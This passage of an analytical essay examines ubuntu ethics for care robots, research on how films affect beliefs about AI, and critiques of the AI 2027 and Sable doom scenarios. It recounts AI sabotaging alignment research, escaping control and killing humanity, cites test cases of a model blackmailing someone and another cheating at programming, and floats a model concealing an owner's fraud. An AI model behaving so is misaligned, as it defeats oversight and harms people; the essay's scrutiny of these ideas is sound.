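Suppose a woman owns a care robot that has one free hour. Her mother would get 8 units of benefit from its help, and a neighbour would get 10. A utilitarian robot would help the neighbour, but on Metz's view it should help the owner's mother.

A utilitarian can answer that the world goes better overall if people look after their own parents, because they know what their parents need. The robot would then go to the mother as well, but only as long as this produced more good overall. Metz thinks the daughter has a duty that doesn't depend on that.

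The inference from people's duties to a machine's duties is weaker. It is plausible for a robot that belongs to one family, but a hospital's scheduling system belongs to no family, and nobody would want it to favour the administrator's relatives. Metz's argument is therefore strongest as an objection to building every machine to maximise utility, and it leaves open whether some machines should be strictly impartial.

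### Who speaks for a tradition

The South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose, who had written a book on ubuntu, doubted in "But Hans Kelsen Was Not Born in Africa" (2007) that Metz was entitled to present an earlier version of his theory as African. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi went further in "The End of Ubuntu" (2013), arguing that political elites had revived ubuntu for their own purposes and that it suited small communities of the past. Christian Gade found in 2011 that ubuntu had appeared in writing since at least 1846, but that writers first used the proverb about persons to explain it between 1993 and 1995, as apartheid was ending.

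Metz replied to Matolino and Kwindingwi that politicians' misuse of an idea is no reason to stop studying it. He can similarly argue that a recent ethical theory may still be correct, because it is not a historical document. This is a fair reply, but if the theory has to be judged by its arguments, calling it African identifies its origin without giving readers any further reason to believe it.

Selective quotation causes a similar problem. Gygi complains that scholars who recommend Shinto's view of nature leave out its use in emperor worship until the end of the Second World War. The Chinese government's 2019 principles for AI begin with harmony, a Confucian ideal. But Confucius also says in the *Analects* that a good person seeks harmony without conformity, and someone who censors dissent would be less likely to quote that passage.

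A story in the *Analects* also bears on Metz's argument. A duke boasts that his people are so upright that a son testified against his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover for each other, and that this is what being upright means. This passage suggests that a language model that finds evidence of fraud by its owner's father should not reveal it.

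But ancient China also produced Mozi, who thought people should care for everyone impartially. He imagines a man leaving for a dangerous war who has to entrust his family to a friend. Mozi says that even someone who rejects impartial care would choose a friend who practised it, because that friend would treat the man's parents as his own. Anyone choosing a robot to look after their parents in a nursing home might reason the same way. Appealing to "the Chinese tradition" therefore can't settle the question, and impartial concern is not only a Western idea.

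Defenders reply that everyone quotes selectively. European philosophers quote Aristotle on virtue and leave out his defence of slavery, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them. That seems right, provided the person selecting can explain why one passage should guide engineers and another shouldn't. The argument then depends mostly on that reason, which a reader from any culture can assess.

### From "a people believes this" to "this is right"

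Widespread agreement can be some evidence for a belief when people have experience of its subject. People everywhere have long experience of families, so if they agree that relatives have a special claim, they may have learned something from that experience. The people who told stories about magic mills, by contrast, had never seen an intelligent machine. But widespread beliefs can be wrong, as acceptance of slavery was, and people may also agree about relatives because groups whose members favoured their kin left more descendants, whether or not favouring kin is right.

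That last suggestion is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unsupported because its cause has no connection with its truth. Defenders of non-Western ethics also have a debunking argument. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and none from an individual African or South American country. Someone who dismisses ubuntu as the product of a particular place should therefore be just as suspicious of guidelines about individual privacy and consent.

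This reply succeeds against anyone who treats Western principles as neutral and all others as local custom. It doesn't show that ubuntu is right, because two beliefs can both depend on where people grew up and both be wrong. Metz seems to recognise this, since he says his values will also resonate with people from other traditions and offers reasons that a utilitarian can try to answer.

Another reason to pay attention to a community's values, whether or not they are true, is that its members have some claim to be consulted about technology that affects them. A company that sells a care robot in Durban or Osaka will affect people who never agreed to its designers' ethics. The company would have to ask the residents, their families and the nurses, because an old text is a poor substitute for their answers. It would also have to decide what to do if they disagreed as much as older and younger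 Greeks do about AI.

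## The Terminator: what films do to beliefs about AI

*The Terminator* may have taught many people to fear robots, just as Astro Boy may have taught Japanese children to like them. In a passage quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, asks whether anyone would fear lethal machines if science fiction had not prepared them to.

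In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published a report on AI narratives. Popular stories in English usually give AI a body, often a human one, and tend towards paradise or disaster. The Society feared that the gap between these stories and the real technology would misinform public debate, and so affect research funding and regulation. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that talk of superintelligence could distract people from problems AI is already causing.

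In conversation, the objection is usually "You only think that because you've seen *The Terminator*." It combines a psychological claim, that films change what people believe about AI, with the claim that beliefs people get from films deserve no trust. Experiments can test the first claim, but they can't settle whether a film's influence would discredit a belief.

### Ease of recall and absorption

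People often estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973 and called availability. A few years later, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans to compare causes of death in the United States. They tended to think tornadoes killed more people than asthma. Asthma killed about twenty times as many, but tornadoes get into the news far more often.

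One of the experts in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar point about books on superintelligence. Their vivid stories make the subject easy to talk about, but that doesn't mean it poses the greatest risk.

The image people remember from *The Terminator* is a metal skeleton with red eyes. Skynet, the computer network that starts the war, never appears in the 1984 film, and a soldier from the future explains it in a few sentences. Because the robot is easier to recall than Skynet, the film could leave viewers with an exaggerated fear of armed robots and no particular opinion about whether engineers can control a system like Skynet. It could even make them less worried about such systems, if anyone who raises the subject reminds them of a film they found silly.

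Films can also influence people by absorbing them, as the stories in Green and Brock's experiments did. But absorption can make a danger feel close without changing people's opinions about policy much. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding, and the other, with 894, was about protecting satellites from hackers. The writers felt closer to the risks than people who read an expert's short account, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen writer would feel closer to the risk than a randomly chosen reader about 60% of the time.

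The effects on attitudes differed much more, at 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, perhaps because more people already had an opinion about science funding. The science-funding writers didn't differ significantly from people who had written about something unrelated. So someone who leaves the cinema feeling that Skynet is coming soon hasn't necessarily changed their mind about AI policy.

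Some fiction may not persuade at all. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) asked 37 people about their belief in conspiracy theories after showing them an episode of *The X-Files*, and asked another 41 before showing it. They expected the episode to strengthen belief but found no such effect. However, with groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest effect.

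### Killer robots in a survey

The closest thing to a test of how *The Terminator* affects beliefs about AI concerns autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment in 2018 on whether films affect opinions of autonomous weapons, and summarised it for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer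 robots" affected people's responses.

Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that including "killer robots" in the name of a ban campaign did not change support for it. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first.

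This is a fairly direct test of ease of recall, and it counts against the idea that a mention of robot films is enough to alarm the public. But with about 500 people in each half, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect, such as a difference of five percentage points. Comparing the halves also couldn't show what the films had done years earlier, because someone who saw *The Terminator* at twelve could be in either half.

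The link with heavy viewing might reflect such a long-term influence, or people who already distrust the military might enjoy films in which its computers go wrong. Other American surveys have found frequent science fiction viewers more favourable to AI in general, so if viewing shapes attitudes, it doesn't always make people more afraid. The reminder's effect on fans is harder to explain by taste in films, because the researchers decided who got the reminder. Still, effects that appear in only one part of a sample often disappear when somebody repeats the study.

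Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans are mainly afraid of the weapons themselves. That is plausible, though people aren't always good judges of what influenced them, as Ito's memory of *Neon Genesis Evangelion* suggests.

*The Terminator* clearly hasn't replaced every other picture of AI. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The answers included tools, friends, libraries and thieves. On the whole they made AI seem warm and competent, and their warmth increased by 41% over the period. If films dominated people's picture of AI, the answers should have been fairly menacing. But the question was about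 how AI works, so someone could compare AI to a library and still expect it to end badly.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the worry about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human survival, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in the topic they read about.

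These are the changes in people's ratings after reading about threats to human survival:

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

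The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The change was 0.25 points, the same as if one reader in four had moved up a point and the rest had not moved. People still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and they rated the immediate harms as more likely.

The fall of 0.42 is the only result in the table that looks like distraction. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it didn't recur in the larger third study. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four would be expected to pass an uncorrected test by chance.

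So reading about extinction doesn't seem to reduce people's concern about bias. But the critics' complaint is partly about newspapers, governments and funders, whose time and money are limited. A parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between the two dangers, even if its members rate both as serious. Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure that kind of choice. Their results also can't be applied directly to films, because headlines, unlike *The Terminator*, present their claims as news.

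Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, concluded that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. They found that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If four decades of robot films had prepared the public to act on warnings of extinction, campaigners should have found it easier to mobilise people with those warnings.

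### Stories for legislators

The Royal Society's worry depends partly on how politicians respond to stories, because they, rather than cinema audiences, write the rules. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story, expert information or just a description of the think tank. The emails also emphasised either technological competition or ethics, which made six versions. They then counted who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

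Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the plain description, and stories raised it by 34%. The two were about equally effective, even though AI is a technical subject. Emphasising ethics worked as well as emphasising competition. Offices in states with less experience of AI legislation responded more to both kinds of email, so stories may matter most to legislators who know the least about AI.

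Schiff and Schiff's 2024 article about the experiment, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, calls the stories at least as persuasive as expert information. That claim is too strong, because clicking on a link shows interest, not agreement. Someone drawn in by a story may read the fact sheet next.

The stories were also true. One was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. His case proves that such arrests can happen, which a legislator should want to know. An email about Skynet might get as many clicks, but it wouldn't prove that the events it described can happen.

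### WarGames and Mission: Impossible

On 4 June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory*, his 2016 history of cyber war. A few days later, Reagan told a White House meeting about the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could happen. Vessey returned a week later and said the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government computers and communications.

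On this account, the film almost certainly prompted the question, since Reagan asked about its plot. It is much less clear whether the directive would have existed without the film. In the fifteen months between the screening and the signature, the press reported that a group of young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Some officials and researchers had worried about such break-ins for years. The directive also covered only part of what Reagan had seen, since it dealt with intruders but not with a computer that can't tell a game from a war.

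Kaplan also traces the plot back to an expert, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had been warning about insecure networks since 1967. The screenwriters consulted him while writing the film, and he told them that their idea was plausible. *WarGames* led Reagan to ask whether it could really happen, but the evidence came from people who knew about the computers. If Vessey, the general he had check, had reported that nobody could get into them, Reagan would have had a good reason to drop the subject.

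Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David before he signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

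This is weaker evidence than the Reagan story. Reed is describing the president's mood, and he leaves open the possibility that Biden was already worried. The White House had announced on 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, that it was developing an order. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, which are better reasons for concern than the film's fictional AI. To show that the film affected the order, a historian would want drafts from before and after the screening, with a change between them that nothing else explains.

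Morgan's suspicion that surprise helps accounts spread applies to both anecdotes. Reagan watched several hundred films as president, and nobody retells the times a film had no effect on policy. A better method is to start with a policy and look for everything that influenced it. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* comes closer to this in its study of the killer-robots campaign, using interviews with leading advocates and her own observation of campaign events.

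### What a film's influence would discredit

Suppose that films do frighten people about AI, more than these experiments suggest. The objection then becomes a debunking argument, of the kind that came up with ubuntu and beliefs about family:

1. People who believe AI could destroy humanity believe it because of films.
2. Film-makers choose plots that attract audiences, and would choose this one whether or not it was likely to come true.
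3. If the cause of a belief has no connection with its truth, the belief is unsupported unless the person has some other reason for it.
4. These people have no other reason.
5. So their belief is unsupported.

The steps fit together, and the third seems right, because someone who reads the time from a stopped clock has no reason to trust the answer until they check another clock. The second step is mostly right too, although *WarGames* shows that screenwriters sometimes ask an expert.

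The conclusion is weaker than people who use the argument tend to assume, because an unsupported belief can still be true. Suppose a woman puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, then raises it to 20% after watching *The Terminator*. If the film was worthless as evidence, she should go back to 10%. The argument gives her no reason to go to zero, because her original estimate didn't come from the film.

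Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, and about whether the first is true of the people whose opinions matter. An office worker who knows about AI only from The Terminator may well have no other reason for their beliefs about it. Russell does have another reason, the argument about missing variables, which readers can follow without having seen the film.

### A list of scares

The introduction printed with Pinker's 2019 essay lists a longer history of fears that a debunker could cite: Pandora, Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein, the population bomb, resource depletion, HAL, nuclear bombs in suitcases, the Y2K bug and "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that consumes everything. In the essay itself, Pinker calls such warnings "tech prophecy" and compares them to Old Testament threats of punishment for decadence. He traces Wiener's version to the Romantic revolt against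 factories, and perhaps to Prometheus, Pandora and Faust. He thinks events keep refuting the dark predictions.

The list suggests that people enjoy warnings of disaster and will believe new ones too easily, which is a fair reason to expect more evidence for the next one. But the list is a poor record of failed forecasts. Pandora and HAL are fictional characters, not forecasts that anyone can check. The population bomb was a real forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s and after, which did not happen on anything like the predicted scale. But the list omits asbestos, leaded petrol and the hole in the ozone layer, where the warnings were right. To find out how often such warnings fail, someone would have to collect all the serious ones from a given period and count the failures.

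Y2K was a real fault in many programs, which stored years as two digits and would have misread 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and very little went wrong on the day. Some of that money was probably wasted, but programmers had fixed much of the problem by then.

This is a problem for Pinker, because the main idea he takes from Wiener is that a healthy society corrects itself. Its members notice problems and pass on the information, and its institutions respond. He accuses tech prophets of forgetting this. But a warning is one way members pass on that information, so when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the prophet may have been wrong, or people may have listened.

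Pinker has a better example in Weizenbaum, the inventor of ELIZA. In 1976 Weizenbaum told a class that included Pinker not to work on speech recognition, because its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Speech recognition plainly has other uses. Pinker adds that the most technologically advanced countries tend to be the freest, so laws and customs must matter more than the technology. This argument about surveillance is supported by evidence and doesn't depend on the story of Faust.

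### AI and the apocalypse

Other critics compare fear of AI to religion. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Washington Post* article that quotes critics who say claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research".

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, made the comparison in detail in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He found that in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, believers feel alienated from a world divided between good and evil and expect a new world where they will have purified bodies. He found the same pattern in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who divide the world into mind and matter, resent the limits of the body, and expect people to escape death by moving their minds into machines.

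Geraci's main examples in comparing AI forecasts to religion are Moravec and Kurzweil, who promised a new world and looked forward to it. People usually cite the comparison against those who fear AI, but if it discredits forecasts of extinction, it discredits forecasts of digital immortality at least as much.

A forecast of AI catastrophe can resemble a religious story about the end of the world and still be true. Forecasts of nuclear war also describe fire from the sky and a few survivors, and the missiles are real. But people raised on stories of a final judgement may find another one easy to accept, so a forecast's popularity adds little to the case for it. The comparison with religion would be fairer if the forecast's supporters refused to let anything count against it, which critics can check by asking supporters what would change their minds.

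### Silicon Valley's charters

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who lived among the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea during the First World War, argued that their origin myths worked as "social charters". The myth that a group's ancestors had come out of the ground at a particular place gave the group its claim to the land there. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) applies this idea to Silicon Valley. She argues that when founders describe themselves as visionaries whose technology will either save everyone or kill everyone, they are also claiming the authority to decide what happens to it.

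She thinks people who expect doom and people who want to accelerate AI share an old story, in which humans create a mind that either serves them or turns on them. *The Terminator*, *R.U.R.* and HAL are examples of the hostile version, and Data from *Star Trek* and C-3PO from *Star Wars* are examples of the obedient one. She suggests that this story may explain why both camps treat human-level AI as inevitable and argue only about the result.

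The idea of a charter is useful because it directs attention to who benefits. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, and it may add that only careful people like its own staff should build it. A listener has reason to discount such a claim from the company, but little reason to discount it from an academic with nothing to sell.

Schmer-Galunder is less convincing about the two camps. Many of those who expect doom deny that human-level AI is inevitable, which is why thousands of people signed the 2023 call for a pause. She also doesn't test whether the old story caused anyone's opinion. Engineers who had never seen a robot film might still worry about a machine they couldn't switch off, for the reasons Wiener gave.

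A charter can also be true. A Trobriand family might have lived on its land for longer than anyone could remember, whether or not its ancestors emerged from underground. Malinowski studied what people use stories for, but finding out whether AI is dangerous requires evidence about AI.

### Other reasons for the belief

The standard reply to a debunking argument is that an idea's origin doesn't matter once there are independent reasons for it. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs. The following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that makes such bombs possible. A debunker in 1933 might have been partly right to say that he got the idea from a novel, but the physics would have been the same.

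People who argue in public about AI give reasons for their views. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where many AI researchers have appeared. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about cause and effect and about what will happen, and much less about values.

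For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that controlling a superintelligence for good would take enormously complex software that stays free of bugs for a century or more. Listeners can ask, without referring to any film, whether a filter would keep up with an attacker much more capable than a spammer, or whether safety requires perfect software.

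Koçak and colleagues studied what the guests said, not why they believed it or whether their arguments were sound. A debunker can therefore say that the films came first and the guests found arguments later to justify a fear they already had. This may be true of some guests, and it would be a reason to examine their arguments more suspiciously. But a bad motive doesn't make an argument unsound, so the debunker would still have to find the mistake.

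About three-quarters of the conclusions also depended on at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Films could do real damage here, because someone who has watched Skynet defend itself may assume that a clever machine wants to survive and never notice that this needs an argument. Russell's argument is that a machine can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. Pinker replies that human ambition comes from natural selection, and that a machine could do little unless people gave it control of factories and power stations. His answer to anyone who imagines a malevolent machine with all that control is that we shouldn't build it. That advice is sound, but it assumes that everyone able to build such a machine will follow it.

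The debunking argument is stronger when the evidence is people's hunches. Hoes and Gilardi mention a well-known survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. The survey is good evidence if most of the researchers independently based their answers on what they know about the technology, but much weaker evidence if they grew up with the same films and answered from a general feeling. Galton made the same point to Tylor about customs with a shared source.

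This applies equally to researchers who answered with a figure close to zero. Some of them grew up with Data and C-3PO, loyal and lovable characters whose writers were also trying to please an audience. A list of scares that came to nothing also follows the familiar plot of the boy who cried wolf, although in Aesop's fable the wolf does eventually come. Suppose a man gives catastrophe a 10% chance, watches a lot of *Star Trek*, and goes down to 5%. If he changed his mind only because Data seemed nice, he should go back up to 10%.

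## AI 2027 and Sable: forecasts written as stories

In 2025, two groups of writers who fear that AI could kill everyone published stories meant to inform people, whereas *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* were meant to entertain them. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which almost every event has a date, and the other story is about an AI called Sable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the Sable story, had been warning against reasoning from stories for more than twenty years.

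### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky named the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence in a 2003 talk and later explained it in an essay. He argues that people treat films as cases from history even when they don't believe them. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. But when someone proposes building a very clever AI, people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone they might use about a war in another country.

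Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence. Someone had argued that brain implants wouldn't make people much cleverer, because a character with advanced implants in a Vernor Vinge novel didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. The only fact either of them had was that Vinge chose to write the character that way.

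A forecaster can give several outcomes a probability each, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Novelists choose whichever outcome suits the plot, and Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called the resulting distortion "good-story bias". He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and without being replaced. He thought this might be much more probable than an invasion that human heroes defeat, but that it would be dull to watch.

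The author's choice then becomes the reader's starting point. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of people and asked them what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. They started from a number they believed to be random and didn't move far enough from it. Similarly, a reader who starts from marching robots may decide that there would be fewer robots, and never consider an AI without an army.

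A more detailed story is a worse starting point for thinking about the future. If an author settles ten questions that could each go either way, the story is one of 1,024 possible combinations. A reader who knew nothing else would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to think that combination as likely as not. People who begin by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* skip the work of finding that evidence. Science fiction can be partly defended, because someone who has read about a hundred different futures is less likely to mistake one of them for the only alternative to the present.

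### *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. A year later he and four others published a scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), about an invented company called OpenBrain. These are some of its steps:

- Mid-2025: AI agents can order a burrito, but they are unreliable and few people use them.
- Early 2026: OpenBrain's own AI helps it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise would.
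- Mid-2026: The Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research under one company.
- Early 2027: AI does nearly all of OpenBrain's programming, and China steals a model's weights.
- Later in 2027: AI systems improve their successors until they are far better than the best humans at every mental task. Staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging research into its own alignment, and somebody leaks a memo about this to *The New York Times*.

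A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down, and the story has an ending for each outcome. In the "race" ending, the company carries on. Its misaligned AI builds successors that share its goals, makes a sham peace deal with China's equally misaligned AI, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few extra months to switch to a safer design, which works. *Our first project*, an announcement by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, calls this ending "utopia (sort of)".

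Kokotajlo and his co-authors say their goal in AI 2027 is "predictive accuracy", though The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described it as a "detailed fictional scenario". They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and collected comments from over 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded that draft and repeated the process. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that with unlimited time they would have written a range of futures.

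His co-author Eli Lifland said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They wrote what they thought most likely on the main points, such as the timing and whether the AI would be misaligned. They also made themselves choose exact goals for the AI, and Lifland recalls giving those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

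AI 2027 was updated in November 2025 with a note explaining that the year in its title had been its authors' modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can have a probability of just 15%, which leaves an 85% chance that it is wrong.

The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and his co-authors credit him with "the fun parts of the story". His rewriting could have introduced good-story bias, since the spies, the leaked memo and the vote that decides everyone's fate would all suit a thriller. The race ending is closer to the film that Bostrom said nobody would make. It has no battle, and by 2030 the people in charge have long since handed the work to the AI that kills them.

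### Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In the first of its three parts, they argue that a superhuman AI would kill everyone, and in the second they tell a story about how. A company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an AI that reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, and sets it to work on a large batch of mathematics problems. Sable escapes the company's control, a pandemic arrives in several waves, and eventually everyone dies. Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, calls this "a specific sci-fi story" and thinks it has the right caveats.

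Yudkowsky and Soares claim much less for their story than Kokotajlo's group does for its own. On the book's website, *Resources for Part II* states that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that they chose it because it was plausible and easy to write. They set it in the near future because a later date would have required them to make up more technology. They want the story to tie together the abstract arguments in the book's first part, and they say some people find the danger more real once they have imagined one path to it.

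That last reason conflicts with Yudkowsky's essay, in which he complained that a film can affect people's estimates without giving them any evidence. Sable's story is useful if it helps readers understand the argument better, but readers who only feel more frightened should go back to their earlier estimates, as should the woman who raised hers after watching *The Terminator*.

### Ten likely steps

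Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

and if each step has an 80% chance, it is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A reader can agree with every step of a story that is probably false as a whole. This is the conjunction problem, and it is hard to notice in a story because added details often make the story feel more probable, even though they can never make it more probable.

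Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1982 with 115 professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break would follow. The second event can't be more probable, because it requires the first, yet the typical estimate for it was over three times as high. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

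Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real future to be full of strange details that would each strain belief in a novel, so they describe their own story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Readers should therefore not count the story's plausibility in its favour. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a video retelling cut several plot points to save time and made Sable more like existing AI. Each plot point that was cut and not replaced left one less thing that had to come true.

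People can also misuse the multiplication of probabilities. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Silver's percentages for the later stages were probably too low, because a candidate who had survived the first four would have been much stronger than Trump looked that August.

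Lifland also points out that a story can be probably wrong even when each month in it is likely. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the likeliest event will leave it out every month, but the chance of three years without such an event is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%. He thinks *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more strange events, although critics could then have objected to each one.

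### Many routes to one ending

The usual answer to the conjunction problem is that the story is one example of many possible ones. If Sable's exact path and nineteen other paths to extinction each had a 3% chance, extinction would have a 60% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an outcome is often easier to predict than the path to it. They give Sable several options at each stage to make this point, and suggest that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing than one.

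The answer works in chess. Anyone can predict that the world champion will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. People know this from the results of many games, so they don't need to imagine a particular one.

The argument that many routes lead to the same outcome is much weaker when all the routes depend on the same doubtful premise. Yudkowsky and Soares offer three other ways the story could begin. Researchers might find a way to give AI a better memory, progress might stall for years before a breakthrough, or AI might improve gradually until "some Tuesday" when it could win. In all of them, AI becomes powerful with aims that nobody managed to get right. Someone who gives that premise a 40% chance can't give all the routes together more than 40%, however many there are. Further versions of the story therefore add little to the first, as with folktales that share a common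 ancestor.

Yudkowsky and Soares invite sceptics to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. But the dispute is about what counts as unrealistic, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on their arguments. They say themselves that the arguments in the first part of their book "ultimately carry the case".

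According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's group spent a while looking for a good ending to AI 2027 that would still work if alignment took much longer than a few months to solve. They couldn't write one that seemed realistic, because the race with China left too little time. Their difficulty is evidence of how they see the world, since a diplomat who thinks a treaty is more achievable might have found such an ending easy to write.

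Lifland also uses the many-routes answer for a narrower claim. He thinks that once everyone relies on misaligned AI to run everything, disaster is overdetermined, and the biological weapon is only one way it could happen. The answer works fairly well here, because a reader who has granted that such systems control the factories and the armies can easily think of other methods. But the number of methods doesn't show whether the AI would want to use them.

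### Parables and evidence

In November 2025, the three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an attack on the book. They complain that nearly every chapter either opens with an allegory or is itself a story. In the chapter that explains why AI would be misaligned, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but effectively no research on real systems.

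The book's website lists real cases, including a model that blackmailed someone in a test, another that regularly cheated at programming, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think these fit their theory that AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviors. They also object that the theory makes no testable predictions about today's systems. Yudkowsky and Soares don't count a friendly chatbot as evidence against it, because they say companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues say the same reasoning would let someone suspect a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

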